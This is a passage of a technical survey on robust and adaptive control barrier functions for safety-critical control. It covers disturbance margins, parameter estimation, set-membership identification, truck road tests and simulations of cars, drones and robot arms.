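| 2 | 0.63 m | 3.4 m | 1.7 m/s² |

On the level road, the margin moves the whole manoeuvre 1.8/γ metres further back without changing its shape, so the peak braking stays the same.

Raising γ far enough makes the extra gap negligible, but it also makes the braking harder, which matters on a wet road, and it may change the error bound. If the error comes from brakes that respond late, a larger γ makes the command change faster, so the difference between commanded and actual deceleration grows. The designer then has to measure the bound again for each γ.

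### Margins that depend on the state

The same disturbance can do more harm in some states than in others. Mrdjan Jankovic's robust barrier functions take this into account. Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, restate them for a disturbance w that enters the equation of motion through a known function p(x) and never exceeds w_max in size. The margin is

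δ_max(x) = ‖∇h·p(x)‖w_max.

*Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2022) also uses a constant bound on a disturbance whose effect varies with the state.

In the earlier example dx/dt = −x + x²u with the limit x ≤ 2, a disturbance of up to 1 at the input requires a margin of 4 at the limit but only 0.25 at x = 0.5. At x = 2, the robust condition is u ≤ −0.5, which is just enough to hold x at 2 against the full disturbance. The controller u = −x² from Kolathaya and Ames applies −4 at the same point, yet its general bound only guarantees x ≤ 2.25. However, unlike the robust filter, this controller works without a known disturbance bound.

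The bound can also vary with state and time. *Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions* (2025) proves a robust condition for such a bound, D(x,t), and gives a second version for the difference between the commanded input and the applied input. A designer could use the second version for brakes that respond late, with a large bound during hard braking and a small one while cruising.

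If u does not appear in dh/dt, the designer can put the margin in the second derivative. For h = D − 36, Jankovic and Santillo's construction, with both of its decay rates at 1 per second, requires

−u − d_max + 2(v_L − v) + h ≥ 0.

With d_max = 1 m/s², the car on the 3% slope settles 0.7 m behind the limit. The guarantee covers fewer starting states, because the initial closing speed in m/s must not exceed the initial h in metres.

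Jankovic and Santillo also simulated two robots on crossing paths, each of which left the other's acceleration out of its barrier condition. The robots collided even though their controllers received new positions and velocities every 50 milliseconds, so frequent updates did not make up for the missing margin.

With several sources of error, the filter has to find the worst combination quickly. *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019) describes a laboratory that may need inputs for 40 robots 60 times a second. Earlier robust formulations solved a nonlinear optimisation at each step, which was too slow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) uses a theorem that avoids this when the possible errors form a polygon or its higher-dimensional equivalent. An error affects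 dh/dt linearly, so the worst case always lies at a corner. The filter checks the corners and subtracts the largest reduction in dh/dt it finds, and the optimisation remains a quadratic program.

### Errors in the effect of the input

A margin that is a fixed number at each state suits slopes and wind. Weak brakes or an unknown payload change the effect of the command itself. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (2021) treats the two kinds of error separately for this reason. If the true ∇h·g differs from the model's by a vector of length at most a_max, the worst case lowers dh/dt by a_max‖u‖, and the condition becomes

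∇h·f̂(x) + ∇h·ĝ(x)u − b_max − a_max‖u‖ ≥ −γh(x),

where b_max covers the part of the error that does not depend on the input.

With two or more inputs, ‖u‖ is the square root of a sum of squares, so the condition is no longer linear and the filter becomes a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic program. The new program is still convex, so a solver can reliably find the best input, though usually with more computation. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (Buch, Liao and Seiler, 2021) presents a robust barrier function for errors of this type. "Sector-bounded" means that the machine's actual input lies between two fixed multiples of the commanded one. The ratio of actual to commanded input may vary over time and with the size of the command.

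The car has only one input, so the condition splits into one linear inequality for braking and another for accelerating. Suppose the brakes deliver between 80% and 120% of the command. At the boundary with a closing speed of 5 m/s, the filter commands 2.8 m/s² of braking with an exact model and 3.5 m/s² with the robust condition. At constant speed on a level road the command is zero, so the margin is zero and the car can drive at the limit. A constant error bound would have to cover 20% of the hardest braking, or 1.2 m/s² for brakes that reach 6 m/s². The car would then stay 2.2 m back from the limit for γ = 1, or 10.8 m for γ = 0.2, even when it is not braking. Modeling the error as a fraction of the command avoids this gap, and can save more distance than measuring the error more precisely.

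The method fails if a_max reaches ‖∇h·ĝ‖, because the error may then completely cancel the modelled effect of the input, and a stronger command may not raise dh/dt.

### Relaxing the margin away from the boundary

A car 40 m inside the safe set gains little from a margin that protects the boundary. The tunable input-to-state safety of Alan and colleagues reduces the margin as h grows. For an unknown disturbance added to the input, their condition is

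∇h·f̂(x) + ∇h·ĝ(x)u ≥ −γh + s²/ε(h), with s = ‖∇h·ĝ(x)‖ and ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh).

The constant ε₀ sets the strength of the margin at the boundary, and λ sets how quickly it fades inside the set. With λ = 0 this is the fixed form that Kolathaya and Ames used. The proof completes a square. A disturbance of size up to d_max lowers dh/dt by at most s·d_max, and

s²/ε − s·d_max = (s/√ε − √ε·d_max/2)² − ε·d_max²/4.

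The squared term is never negative, so dh/dt ≥ −γh − ε(h)d_max²/4. The lowest value h can reach, h*, solves γh* = −ε(h*)d_max²/4. Because h* is below zero, the theorem guarantees that the state stays in a set somewhat larger than the original. A positive λ also helps here, because ε shrinks when h is negative, which makes the added term stronger outside the original set.

In the car, s is always 1.8 seconds. Setting ε₀ = 1.8 s³/m gives a margin of 1.8 m/s at the boundary. With λ = 0.5 per metre, h settles on the 3% downhill slope at 0.72 m for γ = 1 and at 1.5 m for γ = 0.2, compared with 1.26 m and 6.3 m for the fixed margin. Because s is constant, the margin at h = 0 exactly cancels the worst error of 1 m/s², and the car keeps the original safe set. Under the worst error, however, h can fall at a rate of about (γ + 0.9)h near the boundary. A designer who chose γ = 0.2 for gentle braking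 therefore gets braking closer to that for γ = 1.1 on the steepest road.

Alan and colleagues first tested the method on a detailed simulation of a truck following a recorded vehicle that braked from 15 m/s to a stop at up to 8 m/s². Without a margin, the truck avoided a crash but left the safe set (h became negative). It also left the set with a fixed margin using ε₀ = 2.5. With ε₀ = 1.5, it stayed in the set but kept such a long gap, even at constant speed, that other drivers would probably have cut in. With the tunable margin, it stayed in the set without the long gap.

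### The truck tests

The 2022 road tests are the best hardware evidence for this method. Alan and colleagues streamed the same recorded leader to the tractor unit in every run, so differences between runs came from the truck. A real lead car imitated the recording for visual effect, and a human driver steered the truck. The team computed h from the recorded leader's position and speed instead of counting collisions.

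The filter used γ = 0.1 per second and a disturbance bound of 4.5 m/s². A robust filter with the full margin would have been impractical. At 16 m/s, an acceleration error of 1 m/s² changes this truck's dh/dt by 1.58 m/s, so the truck would settle 1.58 × 4.5/0.1 = 71 m inside the safe set. The gap would be about 93 m, compared with the cruise controller's target of 25 m.

The nine settings gave these results:

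| ε₀ (s³/m) | λ (1/m) | Guaranteed lowest h | Measured lowest h | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |
| 3 | 0 | −151.88 m | 2.99 m | 6.19 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.54 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | 0.78 m | 4.34 m |
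| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.64 m | −1.03 m | 2.22 m |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | −7.59 m | −0.86 m | 3.07 m |

Every setting that added at least 4.34 m of following distance kept h above zero, and every setting that added 3.54 m or less failed, whether the margin was fixed or tunable. The fixed margin with ε₀ = 4 and the tunable one with ε₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.25 produced almost the same driving, but the tunable form raised the proven lower bound on h from −202.5 m to −7.01 m. The bound was still a poor predictor of the measured h, which was lowest in the setting with the strongest bound, −3.80 m.

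One likely reason is that the theorem allows for an error of 4.5 m/s² that never ends, while the largest errors on the truck came from a delay in its response. An error of 4 m/s² that lasts half a second lowers h by at most about 3 m. Without a margin, the same error held indefinitely would lower it by 63 m. For short errors, a designer gets a much more useful bound by limiting the duration as well as the size.

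### Choosing the error bound

The most reliable bounds come from physical limits. The range of slopes on a fixed route, the permitted payload and the maximum wind speed for operation are known before the machine starts, and the designer can enforce some of them.

Errors inside the machine usually have to be measured. Alan and colleagues thought it would be difficult to derive a bound from the physics of the truck's engine and brakes, so they took the largest difference they had measured between commanded and actual acceleration and rounded it up to 4.5 m/s². This is a reasonable starting point, but the data came from runs with the old filter, so the bound needs to be checked again on runs with the new one.

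A third source of the error bound is a statistical model. Emam and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which predicts an error together with a standard deviation, and set the bound at a chosen number of standard deviations on either side. Two standard deviations correspond to 95.5% coverage for each component of the error. With four independent components, the chance that all four lie within their intervals is 83%.

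When there is no bound on the model error, *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) proposes searching for the barrier function that leaves the largest possible margin. An engineer can compare this margin with measured errors, but the search cannot show that the margin is large enough.

*A class of unified disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) claims strict safety under any bounded disturbance and includes a version that doesn't require knowing the bound. The supporting results are simulations. A margin that grows without limit as h approaches zero can in principle provide this safety, because it eventually exceeds any finite disturbance. But real brakes have a maximum force, so no filter can hold the car at the boundary against a stronger push. Someone still has to show that the push stays below that maximum.

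### Checking the bound

The engineer checks the residual on logs not used to set the bound and looks at its most negative values over both short and long differencing intervals.

Replaying the recorded error in simulation is a useful second test. When Alan and colleagues added the measured disturbance to their simulation, the original filter violated the limit much as it had on the road. This suggested that they had found the main cause, and it meant they could try the redesigned filter in simulation before using it on the road.

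The test runs have to include the steepest road, the heaviest load and the hardest braking in the claimed range. There also have to be many of them, because three independent runs without a violation of the bound are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation in up to 63% of future runs. Reducing that figure to 1% takes about 300 runs without a violation, and even then it applies only to conditions like those in the test.

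If the bound is too small, only the error beyond the bound causes a violation. Suppose the car with the 1 m/s² bound meets a 15% downhill slope, where gravity adds about 1.46 m/s². Then h settles at −1.8 × 0.46/γ, which is −0.8 m for γ = 1 and −4.1 m for γ = 0.2. The filter cannot detect this from its own equations, so a separate monitor has to compare the residual with the bound during operation, and a single residual above the bound disproves it.

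### Where worst-case design works and where it fails

The approach suits small errors that the designer has measured well. The extra distance δ_max/γ then takes up little of the available room. In the log, the residual stays within the bound but regularly reaches a large fraction of it.

Worst-case design also suits disturbances that are too fast to learn. A half-second gust is over before an estimator has collected enough measurements to identify it. Such disturbances appear as a residual that keeps changing sign, even after the engineer has removed the sensor noise.

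Worst-case design is a poor fit for wide payload ranges. Suppose a truck weighs 2.5 times as much loaded as empty, and its model assumes it is empty. The same brake force gives the loaded truck only 40% of the commanded deceleration, so the robust filter has to command 2.5 times as much braking in every situation. When the truck is empty, it brakes 2.5 times as hard as necessary. In operation, this problem shows up as a residual that stays proportional to the command for a whole trip and changes only when somebody loads or unloads the truck. The error is then constant enough to estimate, which is why adaptive designs such as Kamaldar's use robust filters as their baseline.

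When several constraints are active, the filter may have no input it can certify. For a car driving between two others, the distance to the car in front sets an upper limit on acceleration, and the distance to the car behind sets a lower one. With the exact model, these limits are 1.5 m/s² apart, so a margin of 1 m/s² on each side leaves no allowed commands. On any particular slope, a 1.5 m/s² range of commands is still safe, but the filter cannot certify any of them because no single command is safe on all slopes. Kamaldar describes the same failure, in which the solver finds no solution although a safe input physically exists. In the log, this failure appears as solver failures while the residual is well inside the bound. Some filters, including that of Emam and colleagues, add a slack variable that relaxes the condition when no input satisfies it, and in those filters the failure appears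 as a nonzero slack.

When actuators are weak, the margin takes up a large share of their capacity, even with a single constraint. On the wet road, where the brakes reach 3 m/s², the exact model allows a closing speed of 5.4 m/s at the boundary. An error bound of 1 m/s² uses up a third of the braking and reduces the permissible closing speed to 3.6 m/s. If the car arrives faster, the controller commands full braking but still cannot satisfy the robust condition, and whether the car stays in the safe set then depends on the slope of the road.

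## Estimating unknown parameters during operation

Adaptive control estimates steady unknowns, such as a truck's payload or the gradient of a long hill, during operation. The safety margin can shrink once the machine's measurements have ruled out the worst case. Each method below needs a way to keep the system safe until the estimate improves.

### Errors of a known form

The methods assume that the designer knows the shape of the error and lacks only some constants:

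dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u.

F is a known function of the state, and θ is a list of unknown constants. For the car on a hill, θ is the single number d, the acceleration due to the slope. For air and rolling resistance, Taylor and Ames use three constants that multiply 1, v and v². A payload changes the effect of the input, so handling it requires an extension described later.

Let θ̂ be the current estimate and θ̃ = θ − θ̂ its error. Then

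dh/dt = ∇h·(f + Fθ̂ + gu) + ψθ̃, with ψ = ∇h·F.

The filter can compute the first part, the estimated dh/dt. The second part is the model error δ, and its known factor ψ is called the regressor. For the car, ψ is −1.8 s, so an estimate that is 0.3 m/s² too low gives the same δ of −0.54 m/s as before.

### The adaptive barrier function

Taylor and Ames treat parameter error as lost safety distance. For one unknown parameter, they define

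H = h − θ̃²/(2Γ),

where the adaptation gain Γ is a positive number that sets how fast the estimate changes. (With several parameters, Γ is a matrix and its smallest eigenvalue takes the place of the single number.) H is never larger than h, so the machine is safe as long as H stays at or above zero. Nobody can compute H, because it contains the true θ, but its rate of change is

dH/dt = estimated dh/dt + ψθ̃ + (θ̃/Γ)·dθ̂/dt.

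If the estimate follows the update law dθ̂/dt = −Γψ, the last two terms cancel for any error. H then never decreases as long as the filter keeps the estimated dh/dt at or above zero.

H must also start at or above zero. If the initial error is at most c, this requires

Γ ≥ c²/(2h(0)).

If the error is at most 2 m/s² and the system starts 5 m inside the safe set, the gain must be at least 4/10 = 0.4 m/s⁴. If it starts 0.5 m inside, the gain must be at least 4 m/s⁴. If it starts on the boundary, no finite gain is enough unless the estimate is already exact. The robust filter has no such restriction, so the system can start on the boundary.

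The update law does not use the prediction error. In the car, ψ is always −1.8, so the estimate of d rises at 1.8Γ whether the road goes up or down, which makes the filter more cautious. Taylor and Ames point out that the safety proof holds even if the estimates do not converge to the true values or stay bounded. An engineer who sees an estimate settle in a log therefore cannot conclude that it is correct.

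### Why the first version is conservative

H may never decrease, which restricts the car everywhere in the safe set. In the earlier example, the car is 80 m behind another at 20 m/s, with 44 m to spare. If the error is at most 2 m/s² and the gain is 0.4, H starts at 39 m or more, so h can never fall below 39 m.

The natural remedy, letting the estimated dh/dt fall to −γh as in the ordinary barrier condition, can cause a violation, as Taylor and Ames show. The safety proof would need dH/dt ≥ −γH, and since h is larger than H, the relaxed condition lets H fall too fast. Their example is dx/dt = θ + u with the limit |x| ≤ 1. Their controller satisfies the relaxed condition but uses the extra freedom to move outward. The state and the estimate then drive each other into an oscillation that carries x past the limit, for every differentiable choice of the permitted rate and every constant gain.

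They instead replace h with a function that is flat away from the boundary:

h_a = σ² if h ≥ σ, and h_a = σ² − (h − σ)² if h < σ.

Where the function's slope is zero, both the filter and the update switch off, so the car can move freely until it is σ metres from the boundary. A narrower strip requires a larger gain, because h_a starts no higher than σ². For an error of up to 2 m/s², the minimum gain is 2 for a 1 m strip and 200 for a 10 cm strip.

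In the 2019 simulation of this design, a car subject to the 1.8-second rule started with resistance estimates ten times too high. This error is dangerous because the filter can brake too little when it overestimates drag. A simple speed controller broke the safety limit, but the adaptive filter kept the car within it throughout. The combined controller kept separate estimates for tracking the desired speed and for safety, because the two goals can require opposite updates. It could also exceed its acceleration limits with a penalty, so the test does not show that ordinary brakes would have sufficed.

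*Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) later showed that the flat function can make the command chatter. When the estimate is too cautious, the filter pushes the state out of the strip and switches off. The state then drifts back in and the filter switches on again. As this repeats, the command jumps between two values at high frequency.

### The robust adaptive version

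Lopez and colleagues solve the problem of the unknown H with a bound on the parameter error. If the error never exceeds c, then H is at least h − c²/(2Γ). The filter can compute this number, so it can enforce

estimated dh/dt ≥ −γ(h − b), with b = c²/(2Γ).

The right-hand side is never below −γH. With the same update law as before, dH/dt ≥ −γH, so H cannot cross zero. The buffer b is the distance set aside for parameter error. For c = 2 m/s² and Γ = 0.4, b is 5 m, which replaces the 39 m limit in the example above. The filter also acts smoothly, without the chatter.

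Lopez and colleagues claim a little more than this argument proves. They state that the car stays in the tightened set where h is at least b, but the proof only shows that H, and therefore h, stays at or above zero. Suppose the slope adds 2 m/s², the estimate starts at zero, and the car starts exactly 5 m inside. With γ = 1 per second, h falls to about 3.1 m in the first 1.3 seconds before it recovers. The original safe set is still forward invariant. Mirtaba and Cohen (2026) restate the theorem in this weaker, correct form in *High Order Tuners for Adaptive Safety of Robotic Systems*.

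Nor does adaptation alone make this filter less conservative than the robust one. Suppose the designer knows that d lies between 0 and 2 m/s² and stops the estimate at the ends of that range. Because ψ never changes sign, the estimate rises to 2 and stays there. On the 3% downhill slope, h settles at

5 + 1.8 × (2 − 0.3) = 8.06 m

for γ = 1, while the plain robust filter with the same range settles at 3.06 m. Raising Γ to 40 reduces the buffer to 5 cm, but the estimate then crosses the whole range in about 0.03 seconds, and the design becomes practically the same as the robust filter. If the regressor changes sign during operation, the estimate can move both ways. For a steady slope, the improvement has to come from measurements.

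### Set-membership identification

*Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) attributes the success of robust adaptive methods to the uncertainty measure that they attach to an estimate. Set-membership identification provides one by keeping the whole set of parameter values that are consistent with the data. Each measurement rules out some values:

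1. Start with a set that contains the true parameters, from physical limits.
2. Measure the rate of change of the state, and subtract what the known part of the model predicts.
3. Discard every parameter value that would require a measurement error larger than a bound D.
4. Use the remaining set to recompute the error bound c and the buffer, and repeat.

On roads with slopes of up to 10%, d initially lies between −1 and 1 m/s². If subtracting the commanded acceleration from the measured acceleration gives d to within 0.2 m/s², a reading of 0.4 narrows the interval to 0.2–0.6, and a later reading of 0.2 narrows it to 0.2–0.4. The robust filter can then guard against 0.4 m/s² instead of 1. On the 3% slope, where the true value is 0.3, this reduces the excess gap from 1.26 m to 0.18 m for γ = 1, and from 6.3 m to 0.9 m for γ = 0.2. The robust adaptive filter with a gain of 0.4 adds an error-based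 buffer, which the smaller interval reduces to 5 cm.

The set can only shrink, so the buffer never grows and the safety proof still holds while the bounds change. The computation can also lag behind the control loop because old bounds, though wider, are still valid. This leaves time to smooth the measured derivatives carefully. For p parameters and k measurements, the method solves 2p linear programs with 2k constraints each.

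Lopez and colleagues tested this in 2020 in a simulation of an aircraft pulling up into a half loop, with a pitch rate limit of 50 degrees per second and two unknown aerodynamic constants. Both adaptive filters kept the aircraft well below the limit without identification, but adding it let the aircraft use 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate. The intervals for the two constants shrank by 63.0% and 90.5%. On a second, oscillating manoeuvre, the intervals shrank by only 16.5% and 77.3%, because the motion gave less information about the damping of the pitch rate. This second result also contradicts the paper's general claim that the tightened set converges to the full safe set, since the intervals never grow but may stop shrinking long before they reach single values.

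Lopez and colleagues describe D as a tuning parameter for how conservative the identification is, or as a bound on disturbance and noise. The guarantee holds only if D really is such a bound. If the engineer sets D to 0.05 m/s² when the sensor can be wrong by 0.2 m/s², a reading of 0.1 m/s² on the 3% slope leaves the interval 0.05–0.15 m/s², which excludes the true value. For γ = 1, the robust filter then lets the car settle 0.27 m outside the safe set.

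### Unknown payloads and brake strength

An unknown mass changes g, so its effect grows with the command. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, allow unknown parameters in both f and g and shrink the set of possible values during operation. Finding the worst parameters for a fixed command is a linear program. Duality, a standard result about linear programs, turns that search into extra linear constraints, so the filter remains a quadratic program. They demonstrate the method on two numerical examples.

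Estimating unknown parameters during operation can remove the excess braking that the robust filter imposes on an empty truck. Let k be the fraction of the commanded deceleration that the truck achieves, initially known only to lie between 0.4 and 1. Suppose the driver brakes gently with a command of 2 m/s², and the truck achieves 2 m/s², give or take 0.1. Then k is between 0.95 and 1, so the filter needs to command at most about 5% more deceleration than it would if k were known exactly. If the truck had achieved only 0.8 m/s², k would be between 0.4 and 0.45, and the filter's strong commands would be justified.

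Cohen and colleagues use an integral form of set-membership identification, which avoids differentiating noisy data. Over one second with a constant command u, the car's speed changes by u + d. If the speed readings at the start and end of that second are each accurate to within 0.05 m/s, they determine d to within 0.1 m/s², without an estimate of the acceleration at any instant.

### Reusing recorded data

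Classical adaptive estimators learn from the present moment, so they need motion that stays varied for as long as they are learning. Concurrent learning relaxes this requirement by storing selected samples and using them again at every update. If y_i is the part of a measured derivative that the known model doesn't explain, and F_i is the value of F at the same sample, the additional term in the update is

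Γk Σ F_iᵀ(y_i − F_iθ̂),

where k is a positive constant and the sum runs over the stored samples. With exact data, the error then shrinks exponentially once the samples together determine every parameter.

Two samples can be enough to determine two unknown parameters if they are taken at different commands. Suppose the car has an unknown slope d and an unknown braking error a, so that the unexplained acceleration is d + au. A sample from coasting gives d, and a sample with a command of −2 m/s² then gives a. A thousand samples at the same command give only the sum d + au. An engineer can check this in advance by computing the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix ΣF_iᵀF_i. If it is zero, some combination of parameters is still undetermined.

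Mirtaba and Cohen list concurrent learning as one way to obtain the error bound that the robust adaptive filter needs. If the stored data make the bound fall by a factor of e every 2 seconds, an initial bound of 2 m/s² falls to 0.27 m/s² after 4 seconds, and with Γ = 0.4 the buffer shrinks from 5 m to 9 cm. In practice, measurement noise limits how far the bound can fall, and the designer has to include that minimum, or the buffer will eventually become too small.

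### Errors and limits that the input reaches indirectly

In the car, the slope and the command both act on the acceleration, so a command can cancel the slope's effect directly. Such an error is called matched. A boat's sideways drift due to a current may be unmatched, because the current changes the boat's position immediately, while the thrusters must first change its velocity.

Matched errors remain manageable even when the limit involves the second derivative. For h = D − 36, define a new barrier function

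h₁ = dh/dt + γ₁h = v_L − v + γ₁(D − 36),

where γ₁ is a positive constant. The command and the slope both appear in the derivative of h₁, so the adaptive and robust adaptive conditions apply to h₁. If h₁ stays at or above zero, h does too. The minimum gain now depends on the initial value of h₁, so a car that is closing fast needs a higher gain than a car at the same distance with a matching speed. Kamaldar credits Cohen and colleagues with adaptive formulations for such high-order constraints.

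With an unmatched error, h₁ itself contains the unknown parameter. The safe set that the filter uses then moves whenever the estimate changes, which can leave the state outside the set. Taylor and Ames compensate for this movement by adding a correction to the parameter value in the filter's condition. *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (Kamaldar, Lopez and Slotine, 2022) extends adaptive safety to unmatched errors through certainty equivalence, which means designing a controller for every possible parameter value and then using the one for the current estimate as if that estimate were correct.

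Robot arms raise a related difficulty because solving their equations for acceleration requires dividing by the inertia, after which the unknown masses no longer appear as simple multipliers. Mirtaba and Cohen avoid the division by computing a safe joint velocity and using an adaptive controller to follow it closely enough to keep the arm within its limit, without measuring accelerations. In simulation, a two-link arm kept both joints within 30 degrees even though the reference it was given swung to 45 degrees.

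A modular design separates parameter estimation from safety filtering, so a designer can pair any estimator with a filter that tolerates its error. The filter also needs a margin for the current parameter error to keep the system within the original limit while it learns.

### High-order tuners

The minimum gain can be very large. Mirtaba and Cohen simulate a mass with two unknown constants. Both constants equal 10, and their estimates start at zero. The mass starts at 0.75 m and has to stay within 1 m of the origin. The formula for the minimum gain gives 228. They warn that such gains can amplify sensor noise, excite motions missing from the model, saturate the actuators and cause oscillations.

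Their remedy uses two estimates. The first, ν, follows the usual update law with the high gain. The filter uses a smoothed version:

dν/dt = −Γψ,  dθ̂/dt = βΓ(ν − θ̂).

The constant β sets how closely the smoothed estimate θ̂ follows ν. Smoothing makes θ̂ lag behind ν, so the filter adds a margin of 2ψ²/β to the robust adaptive condition. The proof requires β to be at least γ/Γ. In the example, with Γ = 250 and β = 0.05, θ̂ approaches ν at a rate of 12.5 per second. Both the old and the new filter kept the mass within its limit, but the new one produced smoother commands and used less control effort.

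High-order tuners leave the initial condition on Γ unchanged, so they make a high gain easier to tolerate but still require one. The extra margin can also be large. For the car with Γ = 0.4 and γ = 1, the smallest permitted β is 2.5, which gives a margin of 2 × 1.8²/2.5 = 2.6 m/s and keeps the car 2.6 m further back. Raising β to 25 reduces this distance to 26 cm, but the smoothed estimate then follows ν ten times as fast. In the simulation of the mass, the added margin was low because the barrier function had a small regressor.

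### Composite adaptive barrier functions

Kamaldar removes the buffer and the minimum gain. The filter uses the ordinary condition with the current estimate,

estimated dh/dt ≥ −γh,

which is the relaxation that failed in the example of Taylor and Ames. The difference is in the update law:

dθ̂/dt = Γ[κφᵀ − ψᵀ/(h(1 + h)) + ηFᵀe].

The first term serves the tracking task. It contains φ = ∇V·F, where V measures the distance from the desired state, and κ is a weight. The middle term is the earlier safety update divided by h(1 + h), so it grows without limit as the state approaches the boundary. The last term, weighted by η, corrects the estimate using e, the measured dx/dt minus the predicted one. A final projection step keeps the estimate within the known range of the parameters.

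The proof tracks one quantity that combines safety, tracking and parameter error:

E = −ln(h/(1 + h)) + κV + ½θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃.

The logarithm makes E infinite at the boundary. When E is differentiated, the update law cancels every term with an unknown sign, and what remains is

dE/dt ≤ γ/(1 + h) + κs − η‖e‖²,

where s is the slack that the filter allows in the tracking task. The right-hand side is bounded over any finite period, so E can grow only by a finite amount in a finite time. Reaching the boundary would require it to become infinite, so h stays positive. The estimate doesn't have to converge.

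This is also why the earlier counterexample, which used a constant gain, does not apply to this method. Near the boundary, the composite law pushes the car's estimate toward the cautious end of its range as fast as necessary. Further inside, the measured error dominates, and the estimate stays close to the true value.

The theorem guarantees only a positive distance, which may be very small. Without the tracking term, a car that starts 5 m inside with an error of 2 m/s² and a gain of 0.4 is initially guaranteed a distance of only about 6 mm, and this guaranteed distance then decays at the rate γ. Typical behaviour is much better. On a steady slope, h settles where h²(1 + h) = 1.8²/(γη). For γ = 1 and η = 100, h settles at 0.17 m and the estimate is 0.09 m/s² above the true value. This result does not depend on the width of the known range, which is the main advantage over a robust filter.

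### The car simulation

Kamaldar tested the method on a simulated 1,650 kg car with unknown resistance and the same 1.8-second rule. The car started at 25 m/s, 60 m behind a leader whose speed varied between 10 and 18 m/s over 100 seconds. The car came within 0.17 m of the boundary with the composite filter, but no closer than 2.81 m with the robust filter. Both filters used about the same total braking effort.

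The paper gives two different pairs of average clearances for the same test. It first gives 0.53 m for the composite filter and 6.27 m for the robust one, then 0.32 m and 6.03 m in the next sentence. Both pairs support the same conclusion, but the exact improvement will remain unclear until the author corrects the text.

The choice of baseline matters more. The robust filter had to allow for any three resistance coefficients with a combined norm of at most 20, including negative ones, which would push the car forward. With the published settings, the robust filter settles 2.81 m from the limit behind a leader at 10 m/s, exactly as reported, and 2.19 m of that protects against this impossible push. If the designer had assumed only that resistance is never negative, the filter would have settled 0.62 m from the limit at that speed and 1.9 m from it at the leader's top speed of 18 m/s. The composite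 method would still have been closer to the limit, but by much less.

The test was also easier than the one by Taylor and Ames. The composite filter's estimates started at zero resistance, which makes the filter brake too much, so the initial error was safe. In Kamaldar's second simulation, the initial error was dangerous because an unknown drift pushed a robot toward an obstacle while the initial estimate was zero. The composite filter avoided the obstacle and got the robot to its target in 7.42 seconds, compared with 8.40 seconds for the robust filter. Its smallest h was 0.04, but h in this example is a difference of squared distances, so for an obstacle with a radius of 4.5 m this is a clearance of about 4 mm. On hardware, a 1 cm position sensor error would make that result meaningless.

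The third simulation is the best argument for adaptation. A drone had to fly through a 0.4 m gap between two obstacles in an unknown crosswind. The robust filter stopped the drone before the gap because its margins around the obstacles overlapped, but the composite filter let the drone through.

### What the composite proof needs

The proof assumes continuous time. The update rate must grow without limit as h approaches zero, but a digital controller holds its estimate and command constant during each time step, and the state can cross the boundary before the next update. The theorem also no longer applies if the update rate is capped for numerical reasons.

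Measured derivatives enter only through the term with η, and the safety proof holds even with η = 0. If η is above zero and the measurement error is at most n, the bound on dE/dt increases by at most ηn²/4. The bound remains finite, so in theory the system still cannot reach the boundary, but in practice it can end up closer to it. If the sensor reads 0.2 m/s² too low, the car in the example above settles 7 cm from the boundary instead of 17 cm. Setting η to zero avoids the noise but also removes the correction toward the true value, which provides most of the benefit.

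Feasibility is the most serious gap. The paper proves that the filter always has a solution, but only for unlimited inputs. The simulated car's braking force was limited to a quarter of its weight, which gives a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s². Starting from the published state, even with exact parameters, the barrier condition requires a deceleration of about 4.0 m/s² after 1.3 seconds, while the brakes and air resistance together provide only about 3.9 m/s². The car stayed safe because h was still several metres then, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. Kamaldar lists feasibility under large initial parameter errors and tests on hardware as open problems.

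### How parameter estimation fails

**The regressor has the wrong form.** A design that assumes a constant push cannot represent weak brakes, but set-membership identification can still produce a narrow interval for the push. While the car cruises, the unexplained acceleration is zero and the interval narrows to, say, ±0.05 m/s², although cruising gives no information about the brakes. The first hard braking then produces an error far outside the interval. If the remaining set becomes empty, no parameter value fits all the data, and the controller should return to the original worst-case range. Point estimators give no such warning, so the engineer has to check whether the residual still varies with the command or the speed after the estimate has settled.

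The proofs of Taylor and Ames, Lopez and colleagues, and Kamaldar all assume constant parameters, but a parameter can change during operation. Suppose the road steepens to 6% after the interval has narrowed to 0.2–0.4 m/s² on the 3% slope. The true value is now about 0.6 m/s², and h settles at −0.36 m for γ = 1 or −1.8 m for γ = 0.2. In the adaptive barrier function, a drift of 0.1 m/s² per second can lower dH/dt by 0.5 m/s when the error is 2 m/s² and the gain is 0.4. A designer who knows the maximum drift rate can widen the interval between measurements by the most the parameter could have changed, so that old data gradually lose their influence. For a payload, it is simpler to reset the interval whenever the truck stops long enough to be loaded. These adaptive designs do not work for errors that change quickly and without a known form.

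**The data contain too little information.** An hour of cruising provides almost no information about a truck's brakes, because the unknown brake parameter is multiplied by the brake command, which stays near zero. Set-membership identification is safe in this case because the parameter's interval stays wide. Reducing the safety margin according to elapsed time or the number of samples would be dangerous, so the margin should depend on the computed set or on the smallest eigenvalue of the stored data.

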